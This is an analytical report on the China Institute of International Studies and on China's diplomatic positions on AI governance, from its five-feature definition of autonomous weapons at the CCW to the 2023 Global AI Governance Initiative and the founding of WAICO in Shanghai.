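# The China Institute of International Studies and China's Positions on Global AI Governance

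## The Foreign Ministry's think tank and its writing on AI

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) is a research institute in Beijing that belongs to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its staff of about a hundred study world politics and economics. That field now includes artificial intelligence because states argue, at the United Nations and in talks with one another, about who should write the rules for AI and which uses they should limit. China takes part in most of these debates. In October 2023, China issued a general statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, and it has separate positions on AI in weapons and on the dangers of the most advanced systems. CIIS comments on these matters as part of the foreign policy establishment, but it does not speak for the government and has published little on AI.

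### An institute inside the ministry

Zhang Wentian, the executive vice minister of foreign affairs, proposed the institute, which opened on 24 November 1956 under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and left the Academy in 1958. It was the first body in China devoted to studying international questions. From early on, its researchers helped to write policy as well as study it. During the quarrel between Beijing and Moscow in the early 1960s, they helped to draft the "Nine Commentaries", the polemics in which the Chinese party attacked the Soviet leadership.

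The institute shut down during the Cultural Revolution. Premier Zhou Enlai ordered it restored in 1973, when Chinese diplomacy again needed research after President Nixon's visit had reopened relations with the United States. In 1979 the ministry defined its task as medium- and long-term strategic and policy-oriented research, and in 1986 it took its present English name. It absorbed a State Council research center on international problems in 1998. Since July 2020 it has also housed the Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy Studies Center.

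The institute's current and previous presidents are both former ambassadors. Chen Bo, the current president, left the embassy in Serbia to take the post in July 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Chen Bo (diplomat)*. Xu Bu, the previous president, had been ambassador to Chile and to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and earlier a deputy head of the ministry's policy planning department. Xu was also secretary-general of the Xi Jinping Thought center, according to the Shanghai Forum's speaker profile *Xu Bu*, and the institute's party secretary, according to a biography on the website China-US Focus.

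Staff at lower levels also move between the institute and the ministry. According to his profile at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Ruan Zongze joined CIIS in 1988, served in the London embassy from 1996 to 2000, became a vice president of the institute in 2002, and then spent more than four years as minister counselor in Washington before returning. Others come from outside the ministry. Teng, who writes in *China's Nuclear Deterrence in the Asian and Global Contexts* as director of American studies, joined the institute in 2004 after 25 years of military service.

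In 2013 CIIS had eight departments. Five covered a country, region or group of states (the United States, the European Union, the Asia-Pacific, the developing countries and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation), and the other three covered global strategy, the world economy and current events. None dealt with technology. The departments may have changed since then, although the American studies department still existed in 2024.

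The institute's international office manages contacts abroad, and its affiliated committees represent China in two Asia-Pacific networks where experts and officials meet informally. The institute also publishes an annual blue book on world affairs and Chinese diplomacy. Wang and Li (2026) report in *CIIS unveils annual diplomatic blue book* that diplomats, officials and scholars at the July 2026 launch stressed the value of seeing world events from a Chinese perspective. In April 2026, at the release of a separate report on global security, Chen Bo said the report identified China as a stabilizing force for world peace. His remark appears at the top of *Navigating a new global security situation* (Yang, Charles and Piao, 2026), a page of the *China Daily*. Such publications are unlikely to criticize the ministry.

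The public record covers who owns the institute, what task the ministry gave it and where its leaders worked before, but its influence can only be inferred. A president who was recently an ambassador can presumably get a paper read, and researchers who may be posted to an embassy next year presumably know the official line well and keep to it. No public document is known to connect a CIIS study with any clause in a Chinese text on AI, though outsiders would not see any influence that runs through internal papers.

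### Three texts on AI

The earliest text connected to CIIS is *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper by a CIIS affiliate, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, for the Stanley Center, an American peace and security foundation. The paper is mostly a survey and draws heavily on Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who had urged analysts to focus on existing AI rather than speculate about future systems.

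The paper divides military AI into two uses: improving existing weapons, and helping people make decisions or making them itself. It sees speed as AI's greatest advantage. It says that in a simulated air battle in 2016, a University of Cincinnati program flying an F-15 beat a human-piloted F-22 because it could react 250 times faster than a person. It then argues that in "flash wars", fought with hypersonic weapons and drone swarms, letting machines fight machines might be the only option left, and says this is already the case in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Yet a page later it describes human soldiers as the ultimate decision makers, and says the biggest challenge of human-machine teamwork is ensuring that people can take over at any time. If the machine's value lies in acting before a person can, a right to take over is of little use when speed matters most, and the paper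 does not resolve this conflict.

The paper's outlook on arms control for AI is pessimistic. It cites Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who thought that such arms control was at an early stage because the military gains are large and states would struggle to define the technology or check compliance. It compares AI to electricity, which no country could be forbidden to use. The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements during the Cold War, but the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association considers an equivalent "algorithm-control agreement" unlikely, given relations among the major powers.

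The legal part is mostly questions. Should a commander have to activate a machine because it responds faster than a human? Is the weapon, its maker or its user responsible for the damage? Do the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (no excessive harm to civilians) apply to AI weapons? The paper calls for a definition of autonomous weapons and describes a legal framework as urgent, but it proposes no rule of its own and no ban. On ethics, it quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who thought a single worldwide code would be hard to implement and unnecessary, and preferred to coordinate the existing standards of countries and organizations. The paper closes by calling for governance under United Nations leadership.

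The paper names American, Israeli, Russian and French weapons but no Chinese ones, although its endnotes cite the Chinese military's own newspaper. It also does not mention the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where China had stated an official position the year before. The paper shows how Chinese arms control specialists framed the subject for an American audience in 2019, but it is a poor guide to what the Chinese military was building.

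The only known AI article by a member of the institute's own staff appeared five years later, on 16 August 2024, on China-US Focus, an English-language website run from Hong Kong. Its author was Yuan Sha, an associate research fellow in the American studies department. *China-U.S. AI Dialogue More Relevant than Ever* (Yuan 2024) opens with fakes from that year's American election: pictures of Donald Trump under arrest, robocalls in Joe Biden's voice telling people in New Hampshire not to vote, and a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Congress, the states and the platforms had all reacted, but Yuan judged that partisan deadlock and commercial interest held them back.

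Yuan argues for talks on the grounds that AI makes both countries vulnerable. Americans fear interference in elections, while China fears that hostile actors will use AI to stir up unrest and endanger national security. Yuan calls deepfakes "weapons of mass distraction" and concludes that each government has something to learn from the other. As evidence that cooperation works, Yuan points out that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit in 2023, and supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN.

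Yuan places nearly all the obstacles on the American side. The article cites politicians' accusations of Chinese meddling; export controls on advanced chips, which Yuan calls "repression"; the claim by Sam Altman of OpenAI that the competition is between democracy and authoritarianism; and uncertainty over whether Trump or Harris would continue the dialogue. Yuan examines the motives of those who accuse China of interference, but not the accusation itself. Yuan also proposes no agenda, first measure or way for either side to check the other's conduct. The two countries' shared interest may also be narrower than it appears, since protecting an election from forgery may call for quite different controls on speech than protecting a state from unrest.

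Eleven days after the article came out, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, began two days of talks in Beijing with the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, mentioned plans for a second round of AI talks. Nothing shows that Yuan wrote the article to prepare for these talks, and researchers at Tsinghua University had already argued for Chinese-American exchanges on AI in February, April and June, according to the article list at China-US Focus.

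The third text appeared in the institute's English-language journal, *China International Studies*, though its author, Cai Cuihong, is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. *Global AI Governance* (Cai 2025) describes a field with many layers and no single center, in which rules are fragmenting, a few actors hold most of the technology, and states differ widely in their ability to regulate it. Cai argues that the United States, the European Union and China have adopted different principles and regulatory tools. In her account, China's approach gives the right to development equal weight with security, combines technological self-reliance with open cooperation, and puts effort into capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and regulate AI. She presents this as an institutional choice distinct from the Western path.

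That is close to the government's own account of itself, and Cai's institute at Fudan has a formal tie to the Foreign Ministry, as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute" for 2025 to 2027. Her article is good evidence of the argument that a ministry journal's editors chose to present to foreign readers, but weaker evidence that China's path works better for poorer countries, because showing that would require comparing results.

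Searches in Chinese and English found no article on AI by CIIS staff from 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that they wrote little on the subject, because the searches covered little of the institute's own website, and the blue book's chapters on security and global governance may well discuss AI. Still, if CIIS were a main source of Chinese thinking on AI, its researchers' work on it would probably be easier to find.

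### Where more of the AI work happens

The list of articles at China-US Focus gives a rough idea of who writes about AI. Of ten AI articles there between December 2023 and August 2024, one came from CIIS, one from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), and four had authors from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). This is a small sample from one website, but other evidence suggests the same pattern.

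CICIR has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its researcher Li Zheng took a more competitive tone than Yuan, arguing on the site in January 2024 that no country could risk ignoring AI's benefits or falling behind. CICIR, but not CIIS, was among the fifteen institutions behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). Another was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry and works more on standards and with companies than on diplomacy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also includes CAICT in its account of the association through which Chinese experts engage foreign counterparts on the risks of advanced AI.

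The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has the strongest foreign connection. It has held a Track II dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. In Track II talks, experts meet without speaking for their governments, so they can try out ideas that an official could not. The dialogue had reached fourteen rounds by the middle of 2026. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* names a retired senior colonel who had taught at the National Defense University among the Chinese participants, and adds that some members prefer to stay anonymous. CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* in June 2026.

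CISS belongs to a university, but its founding chair is Fu Ying, on whom the arms control association relied in 2019. The biography printed with Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* lists three ambassadorships as well as her post as vice minister. An institute's formal place under the Foreign Ministry is therefore not a reliable measure of its access to the ministry. Under Fu, now retired from the ministry, CISS has published more on AI than the ministry's own institute and has talked more with Americans about it.

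### How much weight a text carries

Chinese statements on AI come from many mouths, and a quotation from a think tank can pass abroad for the view of "China". No official order of precedence is known. A workable ranking has to rest on who speaks and whom the words commit:

1. A speech or initiative by Xi Jinping. Xi leads the party, the state and the armed forces, and officials below repeat these texts and do not contradict them. They set a direction and seldom contain precise duties. A speech by another senior leader, such as a vice premier, comes just after.
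2. An agreement that China has signed. A treaty in force binds China in law, while a political declaration like Bletchley records consent and creates no legal duty. Foreign governments may reasonably care more about a treaty than about any speech, since they can hold China to it.
3. A position paper, in which the government sets out its view for an international body. The wording is deliberate and official, but it binds nobody.
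4. A statement by a minister or ambassador, or the official summary of a meeting. These apply the line to an occasion, and a summary gives only one side's version.
5. A spokesperson's remark, which is official but often just an answer to that day's question.
6. A think-tank article. It commits no one, whoever owns the think tank.

Domestic plans and laws fall outside this order because they direct Chinese ministries and companies and make no commitments to other states. Writers often mix these levels. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a short compilation by an American institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, draws on a 2017 State Council plan, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 speech at Davos and Xi's July 2026 address in Shanghai. All three are authoritative, but the plan sets domestic industrial policy, and neither speech is a commitment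 that another government could enforce.

No single office in the Foreign Ministry appears to be responsible for AI. Responsibility depends on the subject. Arms control diplomats handle weapons, the mission in New York handles UN resolutions, and the head of the department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side when officials first met Americans to discuss AI in May 2024. Wang Yi oversees them all as foreign minister and also directs the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office. The press release on his August 2024 talks with Sullivan, as translated by Geopolitechs, identified him by his party posts. This suggests that the party leadership, one level above the ministry and two above its think tank, made the decision to keep talking to Washington about AI.

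## Autonomous weapons and military AI since 2018

China has set out its views on autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, where states discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Lethal autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree about a more exact definition, and much of China's position depends on how it defines them.

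On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the treaty's expert group that it wished to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants such a treaty, counted China among 26 states in favor of a ban. But according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the delegation stressed that its ban would cover only use, so states could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons.

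### A ban on weapons with five features

In a paper for the same meetings, which Lawfare quotes, China gave lethal autonomous weapons five features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
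5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It identified the unacceptable group by the same five features that had defined the whole class of weapons in 2018.

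A weapon apparently needs all five of the 2018 features to fall under China's proposed ban. The online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls these features "essential", and in 2022 China suggested banning systems with "all of the five characteristics". But China also wrote that the features of an unacceptable weapon were not limited to these five. If each feature is a requirement, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further, though China may only have meant that the list was provisional.

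An armed drone that searches an area, picks a vehicle and attacks it without asking anyone would fall outside China's 2018 definition if an operator could call it back until the last moment. The drone is lethal, but it is doubtful whether it is autonomous in China's sense, because a person who can intervene has not given up control for the entire task. It clearly lacks the third feature, since the operator can end the attack. If it looks only for military vehicles, it does not kill regardless of target, and if its software stays fixed, it does not evolve. It is therefore not unacceptable under the 2022 paper. China would accept it without requiring anyone to approve the individual target, provided that it stays under human control, that people can suspend it at any time and that it complies with the laws of war.

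If jamming cuts the radio link and the drone attacks anyway, it no longer meets China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. But it is not unacceptable either, because it still discriminates between targets and does not evolve. The 2022 paper has no rule for weapons that fit neither category.

Critics object that such a narrow definition bans almost nothing. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that it excludes many weapons whose use could still break the law in practice. A system might confuse civilians with combatants in a crowded street, or misjudge how much harm an attack would cause to bystanders, yet lack most of the five features. An army would have little use for a weapon that attacks anyone, cannot be stopped and changes in ways its owner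 did not foresee, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would require the military powers to give up very little.

China's best reply is that the ban is only half of its proposal. China said in 2022 that a weapon may be autonomous at some stages of an attack without having indiscriminate effects, and that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defense. It excluded reconnaissance drones, for instance, because their autonomy plays no part in killing. China modeled the ban on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which shows that states can agree to give up one clearly described weapon even when they would never accept limits on the whole technology. The protocol forbids only the use and transfer of such lasers, not their development.

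The reply is unconvincing because the other half of the proposal is weak. China asked for training, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and tiered regulation, but it let each country choose its own measures and how to carry them out. A government could therefore judge its own drone acceptable without having to prove this to anyone else.

### The 2021 and 2025 papers on military AI

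Between the two working papers, China widened the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper to the CCW's sixth review conference in December 2021 and described it as China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI. The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) groups the Foreign Ministry's requests under eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation.

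Many of the requests are general, such as that countries be prudent and never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Others are more specific. The ministry wrote that weapon systems must be under human control and that states must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It wanted humans to remain ultimately responsible, operators to be trained, and militaries to restrict their use of AI data. It also warned against prematurely using technologies that might have serious consequences. These requests apply to far more weapons than the ban China outlined the following August. The ministry did not explain whether human control means approving each target or only being able to stop the weapon.

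The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish". The headline is correct, since the paper doesn't ban any type of weapon. But "gibberish" is too harsh, because outsiders could in principle check whether a given weapon lets people suspend it at any time.

Under the last heading, the ministry opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked countries to remove man-made barriers in science and technology. These points about trade reflect a constant Chinese concern, though they look out of place in a paper on weapons. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) recounts that the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories as early as 2015, and that overcoming such limits became a practical aim of China's foreign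 policy on AI. Because the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes, the ministry was asking for easier access to AI while also calling for restraint in its use.

China returned to the subject in April 2025, when it submitted its views under General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI and international security. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Foreign Ministry set out five principles:

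- Prudence and responsibility: countries should avoid miscalculation and an arms race.
- A people-centered approach: humans bear final responsibility and control the weapons.
- "AI for Good": military AI should help to maintain peace, comply with international law and reduce harm to bystanders.
- Agile governance: states should assess risks early and limit the spread of dangerous uses without hindering innovation.
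- Multilateralism: the United Nations should play its part, and rules should rest on broad participation and consensus.

The ministry made three proposals. First, countries should agree on guidelines that give security and development equal weight and rule out using AI for invasion or hegemony. Second, they should build a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, with each state improving its own laws, ethical rules and training. Third, they should cooperate through dialogue, coordinated policy and help with building governance capacity. The testing system is the most practical of these ideas, but the ministry did not say who would run it, set a risk threshold or explain how one state could examine another's results.

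Under the first principle, the ministry asked all countries, "especially those major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It had made the same appeal in 2021, and it did not explain in either text when an advantage becomes absolute. On a mild reading, a country may try to be stronger than its rivals but not so strong that they cannot defend themselves. Such a norm would constrain the leading country most. The same sentence protects the "legitimate" security interests of others, but the adjective in the Chinese original, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, is closer to "reasonable", which leaves even more room to argue over whose interests count.

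The 2025 document keeps the demand for human control but drops the earlier line about suspending a weapon at any time. It does not mention autonomous weapons or a ban on them. This does not necessarily mean that China changed its position, since it wants to address those weapons in Geneva. In November 2025, its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting called the convention the most appropriate forum for them.

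### An abstention in New York and a weak mandate in Geneva

In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, considered a draft resolution urging states to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote tested China's support for a treaty. The table compares China's vote with its conduct under the CCW. Information on the 2025 vote and the statement before it comes from Mako.

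| Date | Setting | What China did | Its condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | CCW expert group | Called for a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons | The ban should cover use only |
| August 2022 | CCW expert group | Proposed a ban on weapons with all five features and national regulation of others | Wider bans could weaken legitimate defense |
| October 2025 | First Committee debate | Supported negotiating a binding instrument | Only "when the conditions are mature" |
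| 6 November 2025 | First Committee vote on draft resolution L.41 | Abstained; 156 states voted in favor, while the United States and Russia voted against | In October it had asked for agreement on definitions and scope first |
| November 2025 | CCW annual meeting | Supported further work by the expert group | The CCW is the most appropriate forum |
| November 2026 | CCW review conference | Did not block the decision to "elaborate" an instrument | Its 2025 paper had called for consensus-building |

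China's condition that states first agree on a definition is partly reasonable. A state can hardly judge what a treaty would require it to give up before it knows which weapons the treaty covers, and China wrote in 2022 that a definition was the key to any practical control. But negotiators usually settle definitions while they negotiate, and many states find China's own definition too narrow. By insisting on agreement first, China can support a treaty in principle and put off negotiating it for as long as the disagreement lasts. Mako argues that China's criteria help to keep the parties from agreeing.

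In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, which gave countries a basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, preferred thirty days spread over 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

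The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but the text grew weaker with each draft. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

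The mandate extends the talks for two more years, as the Associated Press reported in WNYC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the result and does not mention China. Still, the outcome satisfies the conditions China had set. The talks remain within the CCW and proceed by consensus, and no country has to accept a binding text before agreeing on its scope. Because Russia and the United States were openly resisting, China had no need to object, even if it shared some of their doubts.

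### Intelligentized warfare and the charge of double standards

While China's diplomats discuss limits, its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Jingdong Yuan, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier stage of "informatized" warfare, in which networks carry information to commanders, who then guide their forces. In intelligentized warfare, AI also interprets the information, recommends or makes decisions, and controls some of the weapons. Chinese writers say this improves every step of the military decision cycle, in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A force that completes the cycle faster can strike before its opponent has understood the situation.

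Xi Jinping told the party congress in 2022 to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The PLA is pursuing the two stages in parallel to meet a goal for its centenary in 2027, and its next modernization milestone is 2035. According to Jingdong Yuan, its projects include decision aids for commanders, software that selects targets in the air, at sea and in space, uncrewed land and underwater vehicles, and robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He judges that China still trails the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly.

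Chinese analysts also see obstacles. Incomplete or biased data can lead a system to misread a situation, and an enemy can manipulate the system through cyberattacks. People often cannot reconstruct how the system reached its conclusion, so neither side in a crisis can predict what the other's machines will recommend. Faster decisions also leave less time to discover a mistake. Citing American research, Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy adds that some important military situations produce little data for a machine to learn from. His paper, *The Challenges of the Militarization of AI and Chinese-American Cooperation* (2021), also describes a war game by the American research organization RAND. In the game, with many uncrewed systems deployed in East Asia and little communication, the two sides lost control of a crisis and ended up in a local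 war.

These worries make China's appeals for human control more credible, because its military has practical reasons to want it. They also raise again the conflict between speed and human control that the arms control association's 2019 paper left unresolved.

Some critics go further and accuse China of seeking rules for others while it builds the weapons itself. CNAS noted that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day in April 2018 that the delegation proposed its ban. The timing is weaker evidence for this accusation than it seems, because China had proposed to ban only the use of certain weapons, and holding a contest does not count as use. A swarm that people could call off would also not have met China's definition. The same explanation covers most of the projects that Jingdong Yuan lists.

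The evidence therefore supports the criticism that China has proposed rules that would hardly restrict its own programs, but it does not show China breaking rules that it wants others to obey. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether those programs meet even the looser standard of human control. As a party to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China must review whether new weapons are lawful, but Mako finds that it reveals very little about these reviews. He adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

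The appeal against "absolute military advantage" is harder to reconcile with the PLA's plans. Chinese military writers hope to use AI to "overtake on the curve", or pass the United States while the technology of war is changing. China can answer that catching up with a stronger rival, or even passing it, is not absolute superiority. Jingdong Yuan also reports a defensive motive, the fear among Chinese analysts that American AI could locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea and help destroy them before China could retaliate. But the appeal restrains neither side if each may treat its own progress as defensive.

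Zhu in turn accuses Washington of double standards. He notes that American officials promise that humans will control any decision to launch nuclear weapons, but that the US Air Force has put AI into the B-2 bomber, which can carry them. He also cites Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if China or Russia did. These are fair examples of how each country's suspicion can drive the other's choices. But Zhu does not examine any Chinese AI weapon in the same way, so his comparison cannot show that China has been more restrained.

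As a first step, Zhu suggested that Chinese and American scholars write a joint glossary of AI terms, as they had earlier done for nuclear security. The glossary could establish whether the two countries mean the same thing by "human control". In July 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He saw broad agreement that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. China and the United States had moved toward the last of these in their 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports that the retired PLA senior colonel Zhou Bo argued at the Tsinghua event that China and the United States should lead in making the rules because they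 are the two dominant AI powers. Official Chinese papers instead call for all states to take part in making the rules.

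## From the Global AI Governance Initiative to an organization in Shanghai

China proposed common international rules on data before it proposed them for civilian AI. In September 2020 Wang Yi announced a Global Initiative on Data Security, while Washington was pressing its allies to keep Chinese companies out of their telecommunications networks. He asked governments not to take data stored in other countries without permission, and companies not to build back doors into their products. Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative of April 2022 dealt with security in general, but its 2023 concept paper called for an international mechanism on AI with universal participation. In November 2022 the Foreign Ministry issued a position paper on AI ethics, urging governments to make developers keep AI under human control, ban uses that break the law or ethical norms, and reach an international agreement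 on AI ethics. The ministry also objected to countries that use technological monopolies to hold others back, a complaint that recurs in China's later texts.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's infrastructure program. Twelve days later the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, published its own code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

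The Initiative has eleven points. On sovereignty, China says that companies offering AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or meddle in another country's affairs. On development, it says that all countries have an equal right to build and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It asks them to share knowledge and release technology as open source, and it opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. On safety, it says that governments should test systems according to their level of risk, and that developers should make them explainable and keep them under human control. It also calls for privacy laws, ethical review, safeguards against discrimination and restraint in military uses. Finally, China wants developing countries to have more say and receive more help, and it supports talks within the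 UN on an international institution to govern AI.

Most of this is too vague to enforce. China named no risk levels and no body to do the testing. It didn't explain how to distinguish coercive measures from legitimate security measures, which is what Beijing and Washington disagree about when Washington restricts chip sales. It also didn't rank the principles, so a government whose speech laws conflict with its citizens' rights can cite the Initiative in support of either. The Initiative has no deadlines or reporting requirements. China later departed from its most specific proposal, the international institution, by creating an organization that is not part of the UN.

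### Two resolutions and a training plan

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, two resolutions on civilian AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. The American text, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, passed on 21 March with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The Chinese text, on international cooperation in capacity-building, passed on 1 July with more than 140, including the United States.

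The two resolutions overlap a good deal, since both call on richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. The American resolution also urges states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China's gives more space to training, technology and cooperation among developing countries, and calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. This could be a mild objection to export controls, yet Washington supported the resolution and kept its controls. Neither resolution is binding or sets up a fund, which helps explain why the rivals could sponsor each other's texts.

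Three days after the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. It covers development, safety, governance, public participation and social welfare, and supports the UN as the main channel for making rules. But it was a conference statement, so it created no obligations for states.

Wang Yi made more specific promises in New York that September, when he presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. China committed to holding ten training and seminar programs, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN to keep other delegations' attention on AI capacity-building. More than eighty countries sent representatives to its first meeting.

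### The organization in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Its preamble, printed in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an international public good. The plan's thirteen points extend to data supply, computing infrastructure, energy use and government purchasing. The plan lists more work than the 2023 Initiative did, but it does not assign the work to anyone.

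Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November, a step listed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). At the ceremony, Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement.

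According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the more specific functions of harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. Yicai (2026), a Shanghai business news outlet, adds that WAICO will prioritize capacity-building and match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it.

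These are powers to coordinate and assist. The official accounts mention no right to inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a member. Yicai reports an assurance that membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development or its dealings with others. The agreement has provisions on decision-making and membership, but the accounts do not specify how members vote, who pays, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. If China supplies most of the budget, it may have much more influence than the other members despite their formal equality.

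Besides China, the 29 countries Stan lists are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. The list includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by November. Many more had attended the conference, which drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments evidently wanted to attend without joining, at least for now.

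China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), making China the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). Xi had announced in July that WAICO was established, but on 9 November China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was still promising to get it running, Yicai reported. At the start of December, WAICO had a headquarters city and a list of members but was apparently not yet doing regular work.

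### What capacity-building has delivered

The same plan for training and assistance now runs alongside WAICO. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) summarizes Xi's July speech, in which he promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for thirty countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

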